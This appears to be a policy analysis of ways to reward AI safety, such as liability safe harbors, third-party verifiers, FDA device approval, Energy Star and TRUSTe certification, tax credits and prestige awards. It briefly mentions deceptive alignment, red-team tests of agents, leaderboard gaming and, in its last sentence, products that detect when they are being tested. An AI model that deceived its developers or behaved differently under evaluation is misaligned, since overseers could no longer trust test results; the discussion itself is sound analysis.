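The bill does give IVOs a useful incentive to put suspected problems in writing. An IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, which the developer then failed to make.

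| Bill | What the developer must do | What it gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | Publish a model card and specifications | Protection when professionals use its AI | Introduced June 2025 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Publish safety reports and avoid reckless or intentional harm | Protection from liability for critical harms | Proposed |
| HB 628 (Ohio) | Satisfy a licensed IVO | Legal protection | Still a proposal in July 2026 |
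| SB 315 (Illinois) | Accept an annual audit | No protection | Passed by the legislature in May 2026; the governor signalled he would sign |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | Accept an annual audit and, if very large, an IVO's assessment | Compliance with a legal duty | Bill text dated July 2026 |

### Does the argument for safe harbors work?

The argument for a safe harbor rests on the premises that developers fear lawsuits more than their conduct warrants, that a certificate is good evidence of care, and that protection will persuade developers to seek one.

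**Developers fear lawsuits.** The 2025 text of SB 813 claimed that reducing the risk of litigation would encourage investment, and law firms like Pillsbury saw value in the protection. Yet the main trade associations turned down near-immunity because they disliked the conditions. Those associations represent many kinds of company, so a frontier developer facing many injury claims might have accepted. The threat of damages is weakest for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more than it has. Its shareholders would lose no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from one just large enough to bankrupt it.

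**The fear is greater than it should be.** Some fear is still useful, because the prospect of paying Ana $400,000 gives a manager a reason to fix the chatbot before launch. The Senate committee's staff argued that immunity removes this motive and leaves developers little reason to do more than the certificate requires. Immunity could even discourage companies from looking for dangers in the certified systems they use, since knowing about a danger makes an accident look more like intentional misconduct.

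Supporters of safe harbors can reply that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a chatbot. After an injury, a jury may think a fault was more obvious beforehand than it was. A developer that fears such verdicts might make its chatbot refuse every question about cleaning products, even when a good answer would prevent an accident. This is a plausible argument for some protection against claims over everyday errors, but a poor one for protection against claims over catastrophic harm, where developers already expect to pay for only a fraction of the damage.

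**How well a certificate shows care depends on the certifier.** Freedman told Axios that certification would not remove all risk but would hold companies to a higher standard than the industry's. The committee's staff feared that certifiers would compete for customers by lowering their standards. The threat of losing state approval discourages this, but under the original SB 813 the state would often have learned of a bad certifier only after someone was hurt.

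Even an honest certifier knows less than a court, because it examines a system in advance, using tests it has chosen and documents the developer provides. A court examines one failure afterwards and can order the developer to hand over internal messages. In Ana's case, only the court would learn about the postponed fix. Full protection would let a certificate that missed the fault block the court's better-informed review. Federal law shields the makers of some medical devices from many lawsuits, but only after the government itself has reviewed the device in detail.

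Courts act after the damage, often years later, and a lawsuit requires a victim who can trace the harm to a particular system. A certifier can make a developer fix a fault before anyone is hurt. These are good reasons to have certifiers as well as lawsuits, but not to let a certificate block a lawsuit.

**Protection will attract developers.** A safe harbor saves a developer damages and legal costs, so careless developers gain the most. Suppose a careless developer expects to pay $50 million a year to people its products injure, a careful one expects to pay $10 million, and certification costs either of them $12 million. If certification gives complete protection, the careless developer gains $38 million, while the careful one would lose $2 million and so doesn't apply.

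This could still be a good outcome, but the value of a strong safe harbor depends on the certifier. If the certifier first makes the careless developer carry out $30 million of real safety improvements, the developer gains $8 million and fewer people get hurt. If the certifier accepts paperwork instead, the developer keeps the full $38 million, and injured people bear $50 million of losses that the developer would otherwise have paid.

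A weak presumption may attract no developers. If it reduces payouts by a tenth, it is worth $5 million to the careless developer and $1 million to the careful one, so neither will spend $12 million to get it. California's relevance clause is probably worth even less. Developers may still hire IVOs to win customers' trust, which the Senate committee's staff suggested could be enough of a reward. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for SB 315 also suggests that the largest developers will accept audits without legal protection, at least if their rivals must too.

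A legislature that still wanted a safe harbor could limit it to the risks an IVO had tested, and end it when a developer learned of a serious fault and neither reported nor fixed it. Ana's developer would fail both conditions. A developer would keep its protection if its chatbot gave a harmful answer about household chemicals despite thorough tests on them and no earlier warning. The developer would have to show what the IVO had tested, and the plaintiff would need internal records to find out what the company knew. Lawsuits would therefore be slower and more expensive than under full immunity, so the protection would be worth less to developers.

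## Medical devices: rewards for trusted manufacturers and approved products

Makers of the riskiest medical devices already have a safe harbor somewhat like the one SB 813 first offered AI developers. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has fully reviewed and approved a device, patients hurt by its design usually cannot sue the manufacturer. That reward is for a specific product, but in two more recent programmes the FDA tried to reward manufacturers for good general practices, with lighter review of their software or faster decisions about their factories. Anyone designing a reward for safe AI must also choose between judging each model and judging the company that trains it.

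### Two routes to the market

US law sorts devices into three classes by risk. Elastic bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II and replacement heart valves in Class III. A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer sends the FDA its safety studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The agency approves the device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective when used as labeled.

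A device can avoid this process if it is "substantially equivalent" to an older one that never had to go through it. In this shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the original law, the FDA compares the new device with the old one, which may never have passed a safety review. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and fully approved only 32, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

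The two routes involve very different amounts of checking. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996) gives average review times from a 1987 congressional hearing. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, compared the routes' financial costs in 1995. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a 2010 survey in which 204 mostly young companies reported everything they had spent because of the FDA's requirements.

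| | Full approval | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review time (1987) | 1,200 hours | 20 hours |
| Cost per device (1995) | $111,000–$828,000 | $50–$2,000 |
| Company's total FDA-related cost (2010) | $75 million | $24 million |

The survey also found that the 510(k) route delayed a product by ten months on average.

At an illustrative $200 an hour, the reviewers' 1,200 hours would cost $240,000, or only about 0.3% of the $75 million. Most of the rest probably pays for clinical trials and other ways of producing evidence. The $75 million may be too high, since companies that want lighter regulation have a reason to report high costs, but even a tenth of it would be about 30 times the cost of the reviewers' time. An AI safe harbor that required comparable evidence would cost a developer far more than the auditor's fee.

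### Why only full approval blocks lawsuits

Federal law forbids states from imposing medical device safety requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones. The Supreme Court has had to decide whether an ordinary negligence lawsuit counts as such a requirement.

Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor blamed the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. Medtronic had told the FDA about this model in October 1982, and the agency cleared it under 510(k) by the end of November, after checking only that it was equivalent to older leads. The FDA warned the company not to treat the clearance as an endorsement of the lead's safety. In 1996, the Supreme Court let Lohr's lawsuit go ahead because the FDA had made no decision about the lead's safety that a jury could contradict.

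In 1996, a fully approved Medtronic balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. His doctor had used it in a heavily calcified artery, which the label advised against, and had inflated it to 10 atmospheres, above the limit of eight. Riegel survived after emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled against them by eight votes to one.

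Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that the FDA had approved this particular design after weighing its benefits against its risks. He argued that a jury sees the patient whom a device injured but not the patients it helped, so it might demand a catheter that is safer but works less well. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, pointing out that Congress had provided no other compensation for these patients. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel who said that even the most thorough regulation may miss a problem.

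The protection has limits. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke the FDA's rules, for example by building a catheter with a weaker balloon than the approved design. After approval, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions, and the FDA must withdraw approval if it finds the device unsafe.

### Innovation and injuries after the ruling

The ruling did spare manufacturers some lawsuits. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. After 2008, mass litigation over fully approved devices declined compared with litigation over high-risk 510(k) devices.

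Companies seem to have responded to the ruling. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that approvals in high-risk product categories rose afterward relative to low-risk categories. A count of approvals doesn't show whether patients gained useful devices that manufacturers had been afraid to sell or manufacturers took risks they should have avoided. Physicians also changed how they treated patients with devices, which fits a shift in liability from manufacturers to physicians. Protecting an AI developer could similarly leave the hospital or bank that uses its model to face lawsuits alone.

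The case for the shield depends partly on how much lawsuits hold back innovation. Galasso and Luo found that during mass litigation, which lasted about seven years on average, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to sell a new device in the same product category. Its work in other categories and its patenting did not decline, and new products returned to their earlier rate around the second year after the litigation ended.

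Lawsuits also seem to have made devices safer. Devices that companies introduced during or after litigation had fewer reports of injury and death, and the companies filed more safety-related patents while the litigation lasted. The injury reports are weak evidence on their own, because the economists did not know how many patients used each device, and lower sales would also have reduced the number of reports. If the effect is real, protecting companies from lawsuits makes devices somewhat less safe, but comparing devices before and after a lawsuit does not show how many injuries, if any, the 2008 ruling caused.

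Rogers studied devices that the FDA had moved to a lower class, which provides more direct evidence of what happens when manufacturers lose legal protection. When the FDA moved low-risk products such as ventilator tubing from Class II to Class I, manufacturers no longer had to go through a review, but they lost a legal defence based on having complied with the FDA's requirements. Manufacturers of many Class II devices had that defence in the 1990s. Hospitalisations linked to the reclassified devices were then 61% to 71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected.

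Two further results suggest that fear of lawsuits caused the improvement. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which can't easily escape damages through bankruptcy. And Rogers found no detectable change in safety after the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, when the legal defence was already gone.

These were familiar, low-risk products, so the result may not apply to heart valves or frontier AI. Rogers suggests requiring small device companies to carry liability insurance, so that an insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to check them. In a catastrophe, even a large AI developer would resemble these small companies, because it would be unable to pay for all the damage.

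The results of lighter review are less reassuring for moderate-risk devices. When the FDA moved devices such as soft contact lenses from Class III to Class II, patents and new product applications rose by between 140% and 315%. There was no consistent change in serious incidents, but Rogers's preferred estimate suggested an increase in hospitalisations.

Lawsuits also depend on public information. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let manufacturers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it kept out of its public database. Galasso and Luo count 5.8 million of these hidden reports and 8.2 million public ones. They find that litigation was more common where there were more public reports, but not where there were more hidden ones. A confidential register of AI incidents might help a regulator, but it would do little to help injured people learn that others had suffered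 the same harm.

Even a demanding review doesn't reliably predict which devices will fail. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* describes research by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale on 193 high-risk devices that had passed full approval. Most features of the devices, their studies and their regulatory histories had no significant association with later recalls. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 AI-enabled medical devices and found more recalls among those with missing information about clinical studies. Both findings could be true, because having no clinical evidence may be a bad sign even though the differences between devices that all passed a hard review may not help much in predicting recalls. Recalls are also an imperfect measure, since a careful manufacturer may recall a device that a careless one would leave on sale.

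### Judging the company instead of the software

Full approval suits a catheter better than software that its developer updates every few weeks. In July 2017, the FDA began a pilot called Pre-Cert for software that serves as a medical device, such as a program that helps diagnose a disease. The agency would first appraise the company, and if it had a strong "culture of quality" and promised to monitor its products in use, each product would get a lighter review. The FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains how the plan worked out.

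Nine companies took part. The FDA limited the number because an agency needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget before it collects the same information from ten or more people or firms.

RAPS lists the five principles of excellence as patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity responsibility and a proactive culture. To assess them, FDA staff examined 12 aspects of each company's work, including leadership, risk management and control over changes. They met engineers, security specialists and customer service staff. The FDA staff also identified 250 indicators and metrics that a company might track, including some for complaints, defects, security and rollbacks (withdrawals of faulty updates).

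The FDA learned more from this data than from the companies' written procedures. Some companies could show that they followed a documented process. More mature ones could show that they measured whether their processes kept devices safe, and the most mature could cite specific times those measurements had led them to improve a device. An auditor could ask an AI developer for similar evidence, such as a test result that delayed a release.

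The FDA then used mock reviews to test whether an appraisal could replace part of a product review. In May 2019, staff used the lighter method to re-review applications that the agency had already decided. *FDA Validates Streamlined Review of SaMD Under PreCert Pilot* (Mulero, 2019) reported that the FDA thought the results supported the lighter review.

The FDA's final report was more cautious. It found that short summaries of an appraisal raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had not seen the process. It concluded that reviewers needed either a bare statement that the company had passed, which they would not examine further, or a detailed report to study. Relying on a bare statement requires trust in the appraisers, while studying a detailed report takes up some of the time that the scheme was supposed to save.

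For the next test, the FDA ran mock reviews of real applications alongside the ordinary reviews, which still decided each case. It could do this only for applications made through a route for novel devices, and the nine pilot companies submitted few of these. The route also created a legal problem, because any special conditions the FDA set for a pilot company's device would have applied to later equivalent devices, including those from companies that had not been appraised.

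In September 2022, the FDA ended the pilot and said the approach was not practical without new legislation. The agency could not require participants to provide extra information, and the information they volunteered was hard to compare. The FDA also set no criteria before the first appraisals because it did not want to constrain the design too early, so the findings were not specific enough for regulatory decisions.

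Congress could solve some of these problems, but not the most important one, which is that a company with excellent habits can still build a product that gives the wrong diagnosis. The FDA found that appraising a company could not replace clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It could not yet identify even the low-risk devices for which an appraisal would be enough. Because every product in the pilot went through the ordinary review, Pre-Cert provides no evidence about whether the reward would have made patients safer.

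### Outside appraisals of factories

The Case for Quality programme rewards good manufacturing practices. The FDA launched it as a pilot in 2018 with the Medical Device Innovation Consortium, through which the agency works with industry. An outside team uses a model from ISACA, a professional association, to appraise a plant, and recommends improvements.

According to the FDA's *Voluntary Medical Device Manufacturing and Product Quality Pilot Program*, plants paid for their own appraisals during the pilot. The FDA then used the appraisal data, the plant's compliance record and the company's commitment to improvement to decide whether to waive routine and pre-approval inspections.

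The pilot became a permanent programme in 2021. The FDA clarified in its final guidance, issued in 2023, that the programme does not replace inspections, according to RAPS's *FDA's final guidance clarifies participation in medical device Voluntary Improvement Program*. The benefits listed in ISACA's *FDA announces formal support for Voluntary Improvement Program* mostly concern paperwork. A participating plant can use a shorter form when it changes how or where it makes a fully approved device, and the FDA will decide on the change faster if staffing allows.

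The appraisers do not look for legal violations or award a certificate. RAPS adds that the data can go to the FDA without identifying details, although a plant that wants the benefits must let the agency review its appraisal. These rules encourage staff to talk openly about weaknesses, but they also make the appraisal poorly suited to catching a company that hides them.

The FDA has called the pilot a success. Cisco Vicenty, who manages the programme at the agency, said that it had "impactful results for patients" and significant value for manufacturers. These judgements come from an organisation that runs the programme. Participation is voluntary and costs money, and in the pilot the rewards depended partly on a plant's past compliance, so well-run plants had the most reason to apply. This makes any improvement hard to interpret.

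Suppose participating plants produce two faulty devices per thousand, while other plants produce five. The programme may have cut faults by 60%, or the participants may already have been at two before they joined, in which case it has not reduced their fault rate. Measuring the same plants before and after joining would be better, but companies that volunteer for an improvement programme may be improving anyway. The FDA could get a more reliable answer by choosing at random which applicants to appraise first and comparing them with those still waiting.

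The programme can be useful even if it attracts plants that are already good and improves nobody's practices, as long as inspectors can safely spend less time on those plants and more on the others. That benefit depends on the appraisal correctly identifying good plants. It also doesn't justify a large subsidy, because the plants would have been just as safe without one.

### Whether to judge the AI developer or the model

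After Pre-Cert, the FDA suggested combining company appraisals with reviews of individual devices. A thorough appraisal of the company would cover what its products have in common, and each review would focus on cybersecurity, clinical performance and anything else specific to the device.

The same division would work for AI. An auditor could check once a year how a developer protects its models from theft, handles reports of harm and decides whether to delay a launch. Separate tests would show whether each new model can help with a cyberattack or evade its safeguards. These abilities vary from model to model, and even a developer with a good record may not foresee what its next model can do.

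Checking the developer only once saves a limited amount of work. Suppose a full review takes 1,200 hours, including 400 spent on the developer. Five separate reviews would take 6,000 hours. Reviewing the developer once and then each model would take 4,400, or 27% less. The saving can't exceed a third, however many models the developer releases, because each model still needs its own 800 hours of review.

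A general-purpose model is also harder to approve than a device. The FDA judges a catheter for the uses on its label, and the label on Riegel's catheter warned against both things his doctor did. The same AI model may write software and answer medical questions, and an approval could cover only the uses and dangers that somebody had tested.

Experience with the product matters too. Rogers estimated that a type of device needs to be about 30 years old before the FDA can move it from Class III to Class II without making serious incidents a larger share of reported problems, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to Class I. These thresholds are rough, and AI developers may learn faster than device makers because they can run millions of tests. But the most capable models are often only months old, which is a reason to be cautious about rewarding their developers with lighter review.

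### Products that change after approval

Before changing a fully approved device in a way that affects its safety or effectiveness, a manufacturer must get the FDA's permission by filing a supplement to the original application. Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023), in *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, note that only about 1% of supplements are of the type that requires clinical data. A device can therefore change many times while most of its clinical evidence comes from an earlier version.

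The researchers linked these modifications to a 28% higher risk of recall and a 32% higher risk of the most serious category of recall, according to MedTech Dive. The study can't show that the modifications caused the recalls. Manufacturers also modify devices to fix faults, so a device that had problems from the start might have both more supplements and more recalls.

AI developers change their products more often and more easily than device manufacturers do. They can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools, and any of these may change how it behaves. If customers can download the model, they can retrain it themselves. The protection in *Riegel* covers a device only in the form the FDA approved. An AI safe harbor would similarly have to specify the model version, its safeguards and the tools it can use.

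A good rule would let a developer fix a dangerous fault at once and report the change afterwards, because requiring a full review of every update would delay urgent repairs. The developer would repeat a standard set of safety tests for ordinary updates, and would need a new outside review before making the model much more capable or giving it powerful new tools. The annual check could include a sample of past updates, to see whether the developer had described major changes as minor.

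Lawsuits can discourage repairs as well. Galasso and Luo report that lawyers advise device companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because in some states the plaintiff can use the new design as evidence that the old one was defective. A legislature could remove that risk for AI developers by keeping safety fixes made promptly out of evidence. Injured people could still sue over the original fault and use the developer's earlier records to prove it, so they would give up much less than under the protection in *Riegel*.

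## Energy Star and the market value of a certificate

Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient products, is voluntary, unlike the FDA approval a company needs to sell a new heart valve. Manufacturers apply for the label because it helps them sell. In 2025, the programme had about 1,500 manufacturers and more than 45,000 certified models, according to EPA figures, and nearly 90% of Americans recognised the label. A similar certificate for safe AI could reward developers without subsidising them or taking away anyone's right to sue, but buyers would need to trust it and have a reason to do so.

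### When a certificate tells buyers something

A shopper can see a refrigerator's size and colour but not how much electricity it will use. If nobody can tell an efficient model from a wasteful one, the maker of the efficient model can't charge more for it. A trusted mark lets shoppers tell them apart, and the higher prices or extra sales that result can cover the cost of the checks.

The mark must be harder for a bad product to get than for a good one. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Let p be the share of products that are good, g the chance that a good product carries the certificate, and b the chance that a bad one does. The chance that a certified product is good is then

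gp / (gp + b(1 − p)).

This is higher than p only if g is greater than b.

Suppose half of all products are good, and buyers value a good one at $100 more than a bad one. If 80% of the good products and 20% of the bad ones carry the certificate, a certified product is worth $60 more to an informed buyer than an uncertified one. If 60% of the bad products carry it, the difference falls to about $24, and if 80% do, it falls to zero.

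The value of b depends on who applies and how strict the certifier is. Companies with something to hide may be especially keen to look trustworthy. If the checks are weak, bad products can end up with the certificate more often than good ones, and in that case an informed buyer should treat the certificate as a warning.

### Twenty invented products

Energy Star began in 1992 and for 18 years mostly accepted manufacturers' claims without checking them. GAO's *Energy Star Program* (2010) describes a covert test in which investigators set up four fake companies with little more than websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. Energy Star accepted all four as partners within two weeks. The investigators then submitted 20 invented products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not decided on the other three when the investigation ended.

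One of the approved products was a gasoline-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. The application went through an automated system, and its efficiency figures were plausible. EPA officials said probably nobody had read the product description. The programme also approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes and an air cleaner whose picture showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. Officials questioned the figures for a dehumidifier that was 20% more efficient than any rival, but approved it after receiving an email that confirmed them.

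The Energy Star label was worth money to sellers. Federal agencies generally had to buy products with it or a similar federal designation, and states were about to hand out nearly $300 million in rebates for certified appliances. Two of the fake companies even received purchase enquiries from real businesses.

Only four of the 20 products needed independent verification. Officials contacted the testing body named in a ventilating fan's application, learned that it had never tested the fan, and rejected the product. A light bulb failed because it had no certification from a designated laboratory. But when the air cleaner's application left out a required laboratory file number, officials accepted the company's emailed assurance that the product met the standard. The fourth product was still undecided. Four cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

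Officials told GAO that competitors policed each other and that the agencies tested some products already on sale. GAO did not examine these controls. Competitors do sometimes catch false claims. According to Houde's *Bunching with the Stars* (2022), 21 refrigerator models lost the label in January 2010 after a rival reported that they used more energy than their makers had stated. The agencies did little testing themselves. By the time of its *Integrity Report 2007*, the EPA had tested 172 models in the programme's history.

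### What outside testing changed

Since 2011, a product has needed testing in an EPA-recognised laboratory and certification by an outside body before it can carry the Energy Star label, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ENERGY STAR Program*. EPA's *Integrity Efforts for ENERGY STAR Products* reports that more than 20 certifiers and 500 laboratories take part. A manufacturer can still use its own laboratory. If that laboratory is not accredited, someone must witness or supervise the tests, according to Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Third-party verification required for Energy Star products*.

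The certifiers also test products after they go on sale. The EPA's *2024 ENERGY STAR Verification Testing by Product Category* (2023) requires them to test at least 10% of models a year in many categories. The EPA can nominate up to half of these models, and the certifier picks the rest at random. At 10% a year, a model that stays on sale for four years has about a one-in-three chance of being tested.

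The old system cost appliance makers almost nothing, because they already had to measure energy use for a separate mandatory label. Houde reports that manufacturers opposed outside certification as an undue burden. The burden depends largely on sales. If testing and certification cost $10,000 per model, for example, that adds 50 cents per unit for a refrigerator that sells 20,000 units and $100 per unit for a commercial oven that sells 100. In 2025, five trade associations told the EPA that the programme's reporting requirements were not overly burdensome, but they were commenting on paperwork, not laboratory fees.

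In 2023, certifiers tested 1,218 models and 94% complied, according to EPA's *ENERGY STAR® Labeled Products* (2024). ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) reports that one trade body's 2012 rate of 97.2% was four points above the programme's average, which implies an average of about 93%. So the failure rate barely changed over a decade. The EPA may nominate models it suspects, in which case the failure rate among all certified products is lower.

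Lighting did worse than average. It made up 11% of the tests in 2023 but 45 of the 74 disqualifications, some of which resulted from tests in earlier years. The EPA now watches bulb manufacturers with high failure rates more closely. Without the spot checks, the agency would have had little reason to single them out, since their products had passed the same kind of certification as everyone else's.

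*Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan* (Freedman, 2026) reported in September that the EPA and the Department of Energy had settled how to transfer Energy Star to the department. By November the department had taken over, and more than 30 business groups were asking Congress to send it the programme's funding directly, according to *美國逾30商業團體籲國會 能源之星計畫應直接資助能源部*, from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026). They want at least $33 million, which is about $730 for each certified model. The manufacturers' trade association leads the group, so the companies that the programme checks are lobbying to keep it.

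### Building to the threshold

Houde studied how manufacturers respond to an accurate label by tracking the efficiency of full-size refrigerators on the US market from 2003 to 2011. Most fell into two clusters, a pattern economists call bunching at a threshold. One cluster just met the legal minimum, and the other just met the Energy Star requirement. Few refrigerators were much more efficient than Energy Star required.

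A refrigerator that just meets the threshold still has the efficiency the label certifies, so bunching isn't gaming. But the label gives manufacturers no reason to exceed the threshold, so improvement depends on raising it. The EPA raised it from 10% better than the legal minimum to 15% in 2004, and to 20% in 2008. It usually gave a year's notice, and manufacturers brought out models that met the new requirement before it took effect. Houde mentions that manufacturers might resist by holding back innovations so that the regulator sets a lower threshold.

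To find out what the label was worth, Houde couldn't just compare the prices of certified and uncertified refrigerators. The certified ones had list prices about 12% higher, but they were also larger and more likely to have ice makers and stainless steel doors. He therefore used three comparisons that came closer to isolating the label:

- When the requirement rose in 2008, 1,193 models at one large retailer lost the label without any physical change. Their prices fell relative to those of other models.
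- Sixteen of the 21 models that lost the label unexpectedly in 2010 were in his data. Their list prices fell by about 6% relative to other certified models, and the prices customers paid fell by 1% to 4%. The models' official energy figures also worsened, so the label accounts for only part of this drop.
- In 50 pairs of refrigerators that seemed identical except for energy use, certified models had markups 1 to 3 percentage points higher.

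Houde concludes that the Energy Star premium is between 1% and 6%. He finds somewhat larger effects, around 8%, for dishwashers and clothes washers using national sales data.

Buyers probably keep most of the value of the electricity saved, although he argues that companies capture most of it. He puts the lifetime saving at about $100 for a refrigerator that costs around $1,000, and the extra markup at $10 to $30.

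Even a small price premium can pay for a lot of testing. A 1% premium on a $1,000 refrigerator model that sells 20,000 units brings in an extra $200,000, before the cost of making the model more efficient. Houde's simulations suggest a licensing fee could fund the whole programme, though buyers would pay nearly all of the fee through higher prices.

A premium does not show that buyers understand what they are paying for. Houde (2014), in *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, found that some refrigerator buyers would pay far more for the label than the associated energy savings were worth. Others considered electricity costs and ignored the label, and a third group ignored both. If the label had become meaningless, the first group might have kept paying extra for it for some time.

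### Seals on untrustworthy websites

Buyers seem to have trusted website seals in this way. In the 2000s, many sites displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe, a certifier that relied mainly on applicants' own statements. Microsoft and eBay displayed it, and so did companies whose advertising software had installed itself on people's computers without their consent.

Edelman tested whether the seal was informative by comparing the certifiers' membership lists with ratings from a company called SiteAdvisor for about half a million of the most popular websites. SiteAdvisor rated sites using automated checks. It gave each sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed each site's downloads on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware.

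| | Sites | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely as trustworthy ones to have the TRUSTe seal, so b was greater than g. The result held when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and type, and when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail an automated test.

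TRUSTe (2006) disputed the conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It could also have said that SiteAdvisor was measuring something else. TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal information, and its rules did not stop one certified site from generating 485 emails a week in testing. But few visitors would have known that the seal allowed this. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

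The stricter BBBOnLine seal did better, and Edelman credits its more detailed review of applicants. The evidence for this is weak, since there were three bad sites compared with the seven expected at the uncertified rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. Strictness also limited the scheme's reach, as it had a backlog of applicants, issued only 631 certificates and later closed to new applicants.

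TRUSTe lasted despite its lax enforcement. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years, and it required no member to make changes in response to any of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003. Edelman suggests that some users never learned what the seal was worth and others learned slowly, so later members benefited from the reputation of the respectable early ones. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by his later measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006.

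### A tax credit for buyers of certified AI

Arbel proposes a credit for people and businesses that buy certified AI, modeled on energy-efficiency incentives. Arbel argues that Korean appliance makers and Japanese carmakers redesigned their products to qualify for American incentives, and that an AI credit could influence foreign developers in the same way. This is an advantage over a research credit, which reaches only companies that pay US tax.

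A 10% credit would be larger than the premium Houde found for refrigerators. An ordinary premium shrinks when buyers stop trusting the certificate, which gives the certifier at least some reason to protect its reputation. But a buyer who gets 10% off through the credit has no reason to care whether the certificate is accurate, so the government would have to keep the certifier honest without help from sceptical buyers.

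The credit's cost would rise with sales, not with the amount of safety work. If customers spent $10 billion a year on certified services, the credit would cost $1 billion, even if the developers had changed nothing to qualify. Arbel suggests starting with common-sense requirements and updating them once or twice a year. Low initial requirements would make the credit easy to launch, but leading developers would probably already meet them. If AI developers behave like refrigerator makers, later improvements would come mainly from the updates, so officials would have to be willing to withdraw the credit from popular products that no longer qualified.

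The harder problem is deciding what to test. Arbel wants the certificate to cover resistance to hostile inputs, resistance to deceptive alignment (a model that appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others), the interpretability of the model's core reasoning, and safeguards against autonomous misuse. A laboratory can measure a refrigerator's electricity use in kilowatt-hours, and another can repeat the measurement. Testers can attack a model and count how often the attacks succeed, though the count depends on the testers' skill. There is no comparable unit for measuring the other three properties.

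### Certificates that AI companies can already buy

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Private auditors, not the standards bodies that wrote it, issue certificates after checking whether the organisation has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and kept its procedures under review. In January 2025, Anthropic announced that it had obtained one. The standard sets no limits on a model's failure rate or capabilities, so the certificate is evidence about the company's procedures and not about any particular model.

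AIUC-1, a standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, is closer to a product test. It covers AI agents, which carry out tasks such as answering a company's customers. An outside auditor reviews the safeguards, and testers try to make the agent leak data, give harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. The company also arranges insurance for agents and intends the results to affect its price.

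No published study seems to have measured how much either certificate raises an AI product's price or sales, or lowers its insurance premium. Companies do pay for them, which suggests that they expect a benefit, perhaps because corporate customers ask certified companies fewer questions. But hundreds of websites also renewed their TRUSTe seals every year. Demand from sellers shows that a certificate is useful to them, but it is weak evidence that their products are better.

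A developer could measure the premium without much difficulty by showing the certificate to a random half of its website's visitors and comparing sales between the two groups. Edelman notes that websites could test their seals this way. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones would be less reliable, as it was with refrigerators, because the certified companies are probably larger and better known.

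A lower insurance premium would be stronger evidence of safety than higher sales, because an insurer that trusts a worthless certificate loses its own money on claims. To find the certificate's effect on the premium, someone would need quotes for the same product and cover with and without it. But the insurer would consider only the losses it had agreed to pay, so the premium would be a poor guide to the risk of disasters far above the policy's limit.

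### Can prestige be gamed?

Arbel also proposes awards that carry no money. A presidential medal would go to perhaps three organisations a year for breakthroughs in AI safety, on condition that they publish some of their safety practices or tools. A public leaderboard would show which organisations were first to solve recognised safety problems. He writes that prestige, unlike tax credits, "cannot be easily gamed", because a company can't consistently fake the achievements needed to top a leaderboard or win the respect of its peers.

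Energy Star and TRUSTe certifications both conferred prestige, and companies obtained both without earning them. AI leaderboards have had a similar problem. Meta tuned a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model for conversation, and in April 2025 that version ranked near the top of LMArena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta released a different version to the public, which ranked much lower.

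A company can also climb a leaderboard through luck. Suppose it enters ten versions of a model that are all equally good, and each score has a typical random error of 10 points. The best of the ten will score about 15 points too high on average. If the company may withdraw the other nine, the public sees only that score. Developers can also train on questions that resemble the test, or build a product that detects when it is being tested, as some carmakers did with diesel cars.

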